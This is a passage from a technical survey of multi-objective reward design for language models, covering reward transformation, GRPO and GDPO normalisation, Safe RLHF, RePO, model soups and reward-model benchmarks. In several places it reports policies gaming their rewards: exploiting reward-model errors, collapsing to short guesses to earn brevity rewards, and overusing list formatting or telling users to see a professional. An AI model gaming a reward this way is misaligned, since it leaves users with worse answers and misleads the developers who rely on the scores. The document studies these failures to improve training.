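With raw scores, an extra point is worth the same whether the answer was terrible or already excellent. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, changed this by comparing each answer with a reference answer that is good enough. The transformed reward for one criterion is

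log σ(score of the answer − score of the reference)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ of the gap is the probability that a judge would prefer the answer to the reference, so the reward is the logarithm of that probability. The reward rises steeply while the answer is worse than the reference and flattens once it is better. A small improvement raises the reward 0.88 times as much as it would with raw scores when the answer is 2 points below the reference, but only 0.12 times as much when it is 2 points above.

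Most people would barely notice the difference between an answer that would beat the reference 99% of the time and one that would beat it 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw scores increases the probability of the second answer relative to the first by a factor of about 10 compared with the starting model. Training on the transformed reward increases it by a factor of only 1.01. The transformation also limits the damage when the reward model is wrong about small differences between excellent answers.

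The developer transforms the score for each criterion and adds up the results. Adding the logarithms of the chances is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so the sum ranks answers by their chance of being good enough on every criterion, assuming that the judgements are independent for any given answer. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total, 4.39 points above the references. The first answer gets the higher combined reward after the transformation, because its chance of beating the reference on both criteria is 81%, compared with 45% for the second. If the scores of A, B and C are read as such chances, B has the highest product and ranks first.

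Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained a small reward model for each criterion and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median answer on both criteria. The transformed sum did better in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N selection with N up to 191. When the policy stayed close to its starting point, the gain seemed to come mainly from more balanced answers. The gap between the methods grew as the policy moved further away, because the policy trained on the weighted sum exploited the reward model's errors and got worse. In separate tests on each criterion, the transformation also reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to see a professional. Anthropic's policies had also learned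 to overuse the second.

Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than using raw scores, because the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores then determined where the curve flattened. For helpfulness, the researchers generated 64 answers per prompt and estimated a high percentile of their scores. For harmlessness on its own, they used variations of "I can't answer that". Choosing the references also replaces choosing weights, since a criterion with a low reference is soon satisfied and leaves more of the training pressure for the others. The evidence is limited because the larger reward model used to evaluate the results was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and may share some of their errors.

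### Scale, and what group normalisation hides

Equal weights do not give criteria equal influence if one score varies much more than another. Suppose helpfulness is an unbounded score from a Bradley–Terry model and safety is a probability. An answer with helpfulness −2 and safety 0.2 totals −1.8, while one with helpfulness −4 and safety 0.95 totals −3.05. The less safe answer would still get the higher total if the safety scores were 0 and 1, because the helpfulness scores differ by 2.

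Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, rescales rewards, but too late to solve this problem. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, points out that if the developer adds up the criteria before this rescaling, those that vary most can dominate both the total and the advantage.

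Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* with groups of two answers and two pass-or-fail criteria. If the first answer fails both criteria and the second passes one, the total rewards are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the second answer passes both criteria instead, the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414. GRPO therefore gives the second answer the same advantage whether it passes one criterion or both.

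GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalises each criterion within the group before adding them up:

| Total rewards | Advantages on criterion 1 | Advantages on criterion 2 | Sum under GDPO | Under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.707 and 0.707 | 0 and 0 | −0.707 and 0.707 | −0.707 and 0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.707 and 0.707 | −0.707 and 0.707 | −1.414 and 1.414 | −0.707 and 0.707 |

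A final step rescales the sums across the whole training batch, so adding criteria doesn't make the updates larger. Any weights apply to the normalised advantages instead of the raw scores, which stops a criterion from dominating just because its scores are spread more widely.

GDPO still loses some information about the scores. With two answers, safety scores of 0.80 and 0.81 produce the same advantages as 0.2 and 0.9, so a tiny difference on one criterion can count as much as a large difference on another. Advantages can also cancel across criteria. If two of three answers pass only the first criterion and the third passes only the second, then with equal weights each answer's two advantages are exact opposites and sum to zero. Liu and colleagues give this example but say that GDPO would assign the answers non-zero advantages.

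Another option is to drop the division by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek did for its V3.2 model. The two groups in the table then get different advantages, but criteria with widely spread scores still have extra influence. Liu and colleagues compared the three approaches by training a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO, 29.3% without the division and 32.8% with GDPO. The shares of correctly formatted answers, in the same order, were 76.3%, 0% and 80.7%.

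### When training settles for the easier reward

Criteria on a common scale can still differ in how easy they are to satisfy. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO, while nearly all its answers stayed under the limit. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, the model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, although 12.3% of its answers now exceeded the limit.

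Li and colleagues set a much stricter limit of 200 tokens and tested more ways to combine the two rewards. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

| How the rewards entered training | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
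| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity rewarded only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Most of these policies stopped solving problems and guessed instead. A guess always earns the brevity reward, but a careful solution that runs over the length limit can earn only the correctness reward. If that solution is correct 60% of the time, an equally weighted sum of the two rewards gives it an average of 0.6 and gives the guess at least 1.

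A small weight on brevity may not solve this, because GRPO can cancel the effect of making the weight small. When no answer in a group is correct, the only rewards are 0 for long answers and 0.1 for short ones. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives the short answers the same advantage as if brevity had a weight of 1. Training therefore rewards short guesses on hard problems, however small the weight is. In a second test, which rewarded negative numbers as final answers, the 90–10 split worked for the 4-billion-parameter model but failed for one with 1.7 billion.

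Taking the minimum fails here, even though it would rank A, B and C sensibly. It rewards only answers that are both correct and short, and before training only 0.3% of the policy's answers were both. The policy probably learned from short guesses that happened to be right. A formula that ranks balanced answers first can still train a poor policy if the policy seldom writes such answers.

The last row of the table uses the formula

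correctness × (1 + brevity) ÷ 2

A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a short correct one gets 1. To choose which reward should come first, Li and colleagues trained the model briefly on each reward alone and picked the one that moved the model least from its starting point. In every test, this was correctness. But the reward that moves the model least isn't necessarily the right one to put first, and developers of chat assistants may prefer to choose themselves.

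Programs that could check the answer produced all these rewards, and Li and colleagues chose the second reward to expose the problem. For a chat assistant, the first criterion would often be a learned score, such as the safety model's. A formula meant to reward helpfulness only in safe answers would then also reward it in unsafe answers that the model scores as safe.

### Interference between criteria during training

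In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested whether better ways of combining rewards prevent what they call *cross-objective interference*, where one criterion declines as others improve. They describe a single combined score as the common practice and cite a 2025 report on the chat model Kimi as an example of fixed weights. They compared nine established methods, including weighted sums, weights that change during training, constraints, and methods that compute a separate update for each criterion before combining the updates.

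In their main experiment, they rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity on maths problems. They tested ten methods, including one of their own, on three small Qwen models, for a total of 30 training runs. Interference occurred in 19 runs, and accuracy was always the criterion that fell. But 18 of these runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3 model, eight of the ten methods improved all three criteria, and only the plain weighted sum caused interference. The starting model therefore mattered at least as much as the method. Larger models showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling during training for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but not for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

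Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% for the model trained on a weighted sum of all three criteria. Accuracy fell from its peak in both cases, by 5.9 points with one criterion and 14.1 with three. Most of the three-criteria decline therefore came from training on the criteria together.

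Their explanation starts with the policy's own answers. For a small training step under a KL penalty, the change in a criterion is approximately

step size × covariance between that criterion's score and the combined score

averaged over prompts. A criterion improves if the answers that score well on it also tend to have a high combined score. Suppose a policy writes A, B and C equally often and the criteria have equal weights. Helpfulness has a covariance of about 0.003 with the combined score, and safety has one of about −0.003. The next step will therefore make answers more helpful and less safe, even though the developer gave both criteria the same weight. Raising the weight on safety to 0.6 reverses both signs.

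The rule worked in a test of instruction following, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of training prompts and fell by 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while compliance rose by 0.19. The rule did not predict the fall in maths accuracy, where fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang point out that the rule describes a single small step and can't predict where a long training run will end. Their analysis of longer runs suggests that training can stall when the model gives little probability to the best answer, which may help explain why the starting model matters.

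COVER raises a criterion's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target tested for maths, final accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 35.8% for a weighted sum, but conciseness was 0.86 rather than 0.96. The covariance never reached that target, so in practice COVER worked like a schedule, raising the weight on accuracy at every step until that weight made up 74% of the total.

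COVER works best when a criterion declines slowly enough for the weights to adjust. On a summarisation task that rewarded both covering the source text and staying faithful to it, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four with a weighted sum. They became more faithful, but their coverage score fell from 0.24 to 0.05, and COVER neither prevented nor reversed this collapse.

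## Setting limits and adjustable trade-offs between criteria

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for almost any loss of safety. To avoid this, developers can set a limit on harm and train the policy to be as helpful as possible within it. If they don't want to fix the balance between helpfulness and safety before training, they can build an assistant that allows them to adjust it afterwards.

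### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit. They worked as follows:

1. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
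2. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
3. They trained a *cost model* on the harmlessness comparisons, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Extra terms in the loss pushed the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.
4. They trained the policy to raise its average reward while keeping its average cost under a limit.

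The safe and unsafe labels give the cost scores a meaningful zero, which a limit needs and comparisons alone can't supply.

During training, the policy in effect maximises

[ reward − λ · cost ] ÷ (1 + λ)

where the multiplier λ sets how much harm counts. The multiplier changes as training goes on:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α · (old λ) · (average cost − limit)

The developer chooses the limit, and the weight λ is adjusted during training based on how far the average cost is from that limit. Suppose λ is 1, the step size α is 0.04 and the limit is −3, as in the later rounds of the experiment. If the average cost is −1, the policy is 2 points over the limit and λ rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to 0.92 and helpfulness counts for more.

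Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant. Starting in the second round, they added prompts from their own attacks on the model. Annotators found 53.1% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.5% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which implies it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the changing multiplier. In GPT-4's evaluations, extreme weights sacrificed one criterion, and even moderate ones improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

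Separate questions also made the labelling more consistent. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier rule to models that handle images as well as text. But the limit applies to the cost model's scores, and Dai and colleagues' cost models were wrong about whether an answer was safe for 4% to 15% of test answers.

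### What an average limit allows

A limit on the average safety score can also leave many individual answers unsafe. Take the three answers from the previous section, with helpfulness and safety scores of 0.90 and 0.30 for A, 0.55 and 0.60 for B, and 0.20 and 0.95 for C. Suppose the developer requires an average safety score of at least 0.5. A policy that always gives B meets the limit, with a helpfulness of 0.55. A policy that gives A 69% of the time and C otherwise also meets it, with an average helpfulness of 0.68. Training therefore favours the second policy, and more than two thirds of users get an answer with a safety score of 0.30.

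Adjusting λ doesn't help, because at any moment the policy is still training on a weighted sum, and no weighted sum puts B first.

Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer, but settled for limiting the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer a policy might write is safe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 is within a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

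Their measurements show the same thing on real models. Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.5, yet 9% of its answers had a cost above zero. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average was −6.9 and 23% of answers were above zero.

Safe RLHF also gives no formal assurance that the trained policy meets even its average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this with a method that provides a statistical guarantee. This is useful to a developer who has to show that a limit holds, but a guarantee about an average would not rule out the mixture of A and C.

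### Limits on every answer and priority orders

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, counts only the cost above the limit:

reward − λ · max(cost, 0)

Safe answers then train the policy on helpfulness alone, so a very safe answer earns no extra reward that could offset an unsafe one. In the example, A falls short of the safety limit by 0.2, so its total is 0.90 − 0.2λ, while B's total stays at 0.55 and C's at 0.20. B ranks first once λ passes 1.75. The multiplier λ never decreases, and it rises, up to a cap, as long as the policy produces unsafe answers.

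| Training of Alpaca-7B | Change in helpfulness score | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

RePO was trained against the same cost model used in the third column, so those figures probably make RePO look better than it is. GPT-4 rated answers to a different set of prompts and still found 28% of RePO's unsafe. Penalizing each unsafe answer reduces their number but doesn't rule them out.

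A strict priority order goes further, since no amount of helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score. Applied literally, it picks C. It would also rank an empty answer with a safety score of 0.96 above a good one with 0.95, because helpfulness matters only when two safety scores are equal. A more practical version treats every answer that reaches the limit as safe enough and ranks those answers by helpfulness, which puts B first. If none does, it picks the safest.

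For scores between 0 and 1, a developer can turn this order into a reward by using

- the safety score, if it is below the limit
- 1 + the helpfulness score in all other cases.

With a limit of 0.5, A gets 0.30, B gets 1.55 and C gets 1.20. Adding 1 prevents an answer just below the threshold from getting a higher reward than one above it, which could happen with Llama 2's switch between reward models. But it also makes the reward jump sharply at the limit. An answer whose safety score rises from 0.49 to 0.51 gains at least half a point, so small errors in the safety model can change the reward a lot near the limit, and training strongly rewards the policy for exploiting them.

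### Choosing the balance after training

Limits still fix the trade-off before training. To leave it open, a developer needs a range of policies to choose from, ideally all on the Pareto front. Whether a policy is on the front depends on its average scores. A policy that always gives B is not on it, because a policy that chooses between A and C by coin toss is just as helpful on average and slightly safer. Researchers usually plot the front from these averages, so it can look excellent without showing that some policies swing between extremes.

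The obvious way to trace the front is to train a separate policy for each set of weights, but the cost grows with every point. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one policy per reward, all from the same starting model. They then average the policies' parameters. With two policies, the parameters of the "soup" are

λ · (parameters of policy 1) + (1 − λ) · (parameters of policy 2)

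where λ now stands for the share of the first policy. Changing the balance requires no training, and the soup is as fast to run as a single model. Averaging normally fails for networks trained from scratch. It works here because pretraining keeps the fine-tuned policies close together, so that the soup scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the policies' scores.

Rame and colleagues tested this on summaries, with one reward model for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. For news articles, the area was 0.367 for soups and 0.340 for policies trained separately at each weighting. For Reddit posts, the areas were 1.176 and 1.186. Soups, which needed only two training runs, thus gave almost the same front as training many separate policies. Their chat experiments are weaker evidence, because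 all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so the criteria were unlikely to conflict.

A soup averages the weights of its policies instead of picking one policy at random for each answer. Averaging a policy that writes A with one that writes C might therefore produce something like B, or a fourth kind of answer, so a developer has to test each mixture for safety before offering it.

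### Policies that take the weights as input

Another option is a single policy that takes the desired weights as input along with the prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) calls this a *preference-conditioned policy*. A user who wants mostly helpfulness might set its weight to 0.8 and the other criterion's to 0.2, and the policy would answer differently than with equal weights. Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024, puts this information in the prompt itself.

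Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, argue that one model trained for every weighting can't match a model trained for just one. Their method, HoE, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, divides the work among small specialised parts:

1. It takes a policy already trained for each criterion, subtracts the shared starting model's parameters, and compresses the difference into an *adapter*, a small add-on to the starting model.
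2. It merges these differences into further adapters for mixed weightings, such as half and half.
3. It trains *routers*, tiny layers that decide how much each adapter contributes as the model writes. Each router specialises in one weighting.
4. When a user supplies weights, it combines the adapters and routers whose own weightings are nearest.

The routers train on whichever criterion is doing worst after weighting. This resembles judging each answer by its lower score, which ranks B first among single answers. But the formula uses the policy's average scores, and a mixture of A and C can average 0.59 on both criteria, while B's lower score is 0.55. So even this rule would favour the mixture.

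In seven tests with two criteria, HoE produced a better front than either rewarded soups or MOD, which runs every policy and mixes their next-token probabilities. HoE also beat Rewards-in-Context in five of the seven. Rewards-in-Context did slightly better at some weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the trade-off that matters most for many chat assistants.

Li and colleagues also used the five HelpSteer criteria. The table gives each method's average score with equal weights, then how much the complexity and verbosity scores rose when the weight on each of those two went from 0.20 to 0.33. The last column gives each method's time as a multiple of the time a single model takes, measured in a separate test with three criteria.

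| Method | Average score | Rise in complexity | Rise in verbosity | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 58.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| MOD | 60.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 61.1 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| HoE | 62.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

HoE had the best average but responded least to the new weights. Rewards-in-Context responded most on verbosity, but its correctness score fell by 8 points. A developer who wants users to notice a difference when they move a slider should therefore check how much the answers change as well as where the Pareto front lies. All these scores come from reward models, so they could partly reflect how well the policies exploit those models rather than how good the answers are.

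Li and colleagues describe HoE as mostly free of training, which is true only if someone has already trained a policy for each criterion. Training three such policies from scratch took about 126 hours on four A100 processors, and the routers took about six more. Rewards-in-Context took 91 hours in total. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes using a small portfolio of policies to serve many weightings, instead of a single policy or one per weighting.

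### Balancing criteria without a reward model

DPO extends to several criteria if each has its own preference labels. The simplest extension uses a weighted sum of the DPO losses for each criterion. But the model update that most improves one criterion may make another worse.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that corrects each training step to reduce this conflict. RACO calculates the weighted step, then searches nearby for a step that does more for whichever criterion would gain least. Suppose quality and brevity have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their best directions are equally strong and 120 degrees apart. If a full step in either direction improves its own criterion by 1, the weighted step improves quality by 0.70 but worsens brevity by 0.20. With a correction strength of 0.4, the setting used for several of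 the models, the step improves quality by 0.56 and brevity by 0.09. RACO also caps each criterion's share of the correction at its weight, because uncapped corrections favored the less important criterion too much.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. People had labelled the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one was automatically labelled as better on brevity. The two labels disagreed in 60% of pairs. Making the model favour either summary in such a pair works against one of the criteria, so improving on both depends on how the pairs combine. RACO still had a better front than two other reward-free methods, on both a Qwen and a Llama model. This front measures how well the policies separated held-out pairs, not how people judged their summaries. RACO also did better when models scored newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness.

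The safety results were less consistent. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the other methods, prioritizing harmlessness. When helpfulness was weighted at 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons, depending on the model and the competing method. When harmlessness had that weight, RACO's win rate fell as low as 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness. That trade-off is wrong for a developer with a firm safety requirement, and nothing in the method prevents it. RACO also needs a new training run for each set of weights.

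### Who should set the trade-off

By default, the developer decides the balance between criteria by setting the weights and limits and choosing the annotators. Rame and colleagues object that fixing this balance before training leaves the decision to engineers and makes it hard for others to see. When people choose from a range of trained policies instead, they can at least see what they would lose with each one.

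Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the balance between criteria should be set for each user. She objects that combined labels serve the majority at the expense of everyone else. Averaging people's preferred weights can be even worse. If 60% of users want a weight of 0.2 on caution and 40% want 0.9, the average is 0.48, which suits nobody. Gârbacea also cites Arrow's theorem, under which no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, but concludes from it that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgement. That seems right, but deciding which preferences an assistant should adapt to involves one too.

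The main argument for shared preferences is accountability. If an assistant behaves differently for each user, auditors can't test it once and know how it treats everyone. An assistant that has learned a user's weaknesses can also manipulate that user more effectively, or confirm what they already believe. And learning someone's preferences means collecting intimate information about them.

Gârbacea proposes personalising within bounds. Tone, length and technical level would follow the user, while factual accuracy and safety-critical information would stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and need safeguards. The division is sensible but hardest to apply where the user is the only person at risk. For example, someone who has taken paracetamol and asks about ibuprofen may say they dislike warnings. Gârbacea would personalise behaviour that mainly affects the user,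 which suggests leaving the warning out, but she also says that content that could harm users must not vary.

There is also a practical obstacle. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that users seldom state explicit weights, and few people could say whether they want a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 on harmlessness. A system could infer the weights from users' behaviour, which carries privacy risks, or offer several answers and let the user pick.

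In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) train a policy for users who see several answers and choose one. In their example, answers lie on a line from 0 to 1. One user's reward is 1 − y², highest at 0, and the other's is 1 − (1 − y)², highest at 1. Training on the equally weighted sum produces only the middle answer, which scores 0.75 for both. If each user will see two answers and choose one, the best policy spreads its answers evenly along the line, and each user's choice averages 0.83. A user who sees only one of these answers averages 0.67, so the variety helps only if users do choose. Users don't have to tell the provider how they weight the criteria, but the model must generate at least two answers per request.

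A developer can set one limit for all users and let each user choose among the answers or policies that meet it. Every answer to the ibuprofen question, for example, would have to name the conditions that make the drug unsafe, but the user could choose whether the rest takes two sentences or ten. The developer would have to check that the limit holds at every weighting users can choose, because neither a model soup nor a conditioned policy enforces a limit by itself.

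## Testing a reward model on shared benchmarks

Developers usually test a reward model before training an assistant against its scores, because a full training run is expensive and poor scores would waste it. The standard test is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers whose correct ranking the builders already know. The reward model scores every answer, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which it gives the best answer the highest score.

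### Pairs and sets of four

A reward model that scores answers at random will pick the good one 50% of the time from two answers and 25% of the time from four. Sets of four are also harder for a competent model, because the good answer has to outscore three others. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 was right on 84.2% of pairs from the benchmark RewardBench 2. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 71.0% for the same model with four answers per prompt. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same format.

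### What the main benchmarks test

The table draws on descriptions from Liu and colleagues at Skywork and from *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

| Benchmark | Test items | Source of the known order | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs from 23 sources | partly automatic construction, then manual checks | chat, difficult chat, safety, reasoning |
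| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, usually with four answers | programs, model judges and manual checks | six skills, mostly on new prompts |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts with six answers each | correct answers and flawed ones | substance against style |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs | known solutions | correctness on hard questions |
| PPE Preference | about 16,000 pairs | votes by Chatbot Arena users | what users like |
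| PPE Correctness | 32 answers per prompt | known solutions | correctness in maths, code, knowledge and following instructions |
| RMB | 49 kinds of task, in pairs and larger sets | GPT-4's ratings, checked by people | helpfulness and harmlessness |

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models. By mid-2025 its leaderboard listed 166 models, and the best scored above 95%, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

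Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it. Most of its prompts are unpublished requests from real users, while earlier benchmarks had mostly reused prompts from tests of chat models. The six skills needed different methods:

- **Factuality.** Some models received instructions to slip subtle errors into their answers. Two language models then judged each answer, and it stayed in only if they agreed.
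- **Precise instructions.** A program checks a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u".
- **Maths.** A majority vote among answers suggested the solution, and the researchers verified every item by hand.
- **Safety.** A model judged from written rubrics whether each answer complied with the request, and people checked the results.
- **Focus.** A language model slightly rewrote the prompt, so that answers to the rewritten version missed the point of the original.
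- **Ties.** Several answers are equally right, as when the user asks for a colour of the rainbow.

On ties, where a question has several right answers, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It gets more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. If "red" and "green" are right and "brown" is wrong, scores of 4, 3 and 1 meet both criteria. If "green" scored 1.5 instead, the order would still be correct, but the gap between the two right answers (2.5) would be larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.5).

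The overall score is the unweighted average of the six skill scores. Focus has 495 prompts and Ties has 102, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt.

RM-Bench measures how easily style misleads a reward model. For each chat prompt, GPT-4o wrote a good answer, and the benchmark's builders made a wrong version by inserting an error, sometimes by changing a single word. The right and wrong answers each come in three styles: short, long, and long with headings, bold text and lists. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the richer style in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the hard ones.

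| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (Llama) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

On the hard comparisons, the first model does worse than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the same preference data and got 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%. Tripling the model's size made almost no difference to its bias toward style, so the training data are the more likely cause of that bias.

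JudgeBench and PPE Correctness use questions with known solutions, so scores don't depend on taste. PPE Preference instead tests agreement with people's votes. In Lai and colleagues' tests on this benchmark, even very strong judges such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched users' choices only 62% to 70% of the time. A score near 100% is unlikely because users disagree with each other.

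### Tests of varied preferences

All these benchmarks score reward models as if one answer were best for everyone. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) instead vary what the user wants. For each of 1,097 requests, they had language models write four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then rewrote each request four times, so that each version called for a different answer. For a question about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. The reward model has to rank the answers differently for each version.

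In Zhou and Li's test, the best of 24 reward models and judges picked the right answer out of four only 49.3% of the time. Zhou and Li also worded each request in three ways and checked whether the ranking of the answers stayed the same. It did in 58% of cases for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four answers at once, was about as accurate, but its ranking stayed the same in only 16% of cases. Models wrote both the requests and the answers, so it is unknown whether text written by people would give the same results.

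*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on the preferences of individual users. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of what the person asking wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that followed the list and a rejected answer that deliberately avoided it. Human raters gave the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones about 1.5. The chosen answers also averaged higher for helpfulness, at 4.9 against 4.4, so the answers in each pair tend to differ slightly in general quality too.

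Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate judge, scoring 72% to 76% depending on the subject. But in this main test the reward models had neither the list of the user's wishes nor the user's history, and a question alone seldom reveals what a particular person wants. The scores therefore mostly measure how well general quality predicts individual wishes, and Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to overlap between the two. Adding the user's raw history to the prompt made reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a predicted list of wishes.

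### Leading scores

Skywork's experimental 8-billion-parameter model, the one trained partly on reversed pairs, has the highest published scores on several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Leading score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.8% | Skywork, experimental |
| RewardBench 2 | 86.5% | Skywork, experimental |
| RM-Bench | 96.0% | Skywork, experimental |
| JudgeBench | 86.2% | OpenAI's o3-mini, high reasoning effort |
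| PPE Preference | 79.8% | Skywork, experimental |
| PPE Correctness | 87.2% | Skywork, experimental |
| RMB | 89.3% | Skywork, experimental |
| RMGAP, four answers | 49.3% | Qwen3-235B |

*Skill-RM* (June 2026) gives a language model a packaged evaluation procedure. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, it scored 85.0% on RewardBench 2, 91.5% on RM-Bench and 82.1% on JudgeBench. None of these results includes the strongest language models of late 2026, which might do better as judges, particularly on maths and code.

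### How a high score can mislead

A reward model can do well on a benchmark by picking up an accidental pattern in how the benchmark was built. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that in RewardBench's maths problems, the chosen answers put the result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that gives higher scores to boxed results can therefore do well on these problems without checking the maths.

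GPT-4 labeled the better answer for some of RewardBench's difficult chat prompts. Reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences have an advantage on those prompts because they have learned the preferences behind those labels. RMB might have a milder version of this problem, since its rankings of answers also come from GPT-4, although people checked the data.

Test prompts can also leak into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that the second version of Skywork's first preference dataset left out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Surprisingly, RewardBench scores rose slightly in Liu and colleagues' results, from 93.8% to 94.3% for the Gemma reward model and from 92.5% to 93.1% for the Llama one. The leak may not have inflated the original scores much, unless another change between the versions hid the effect.

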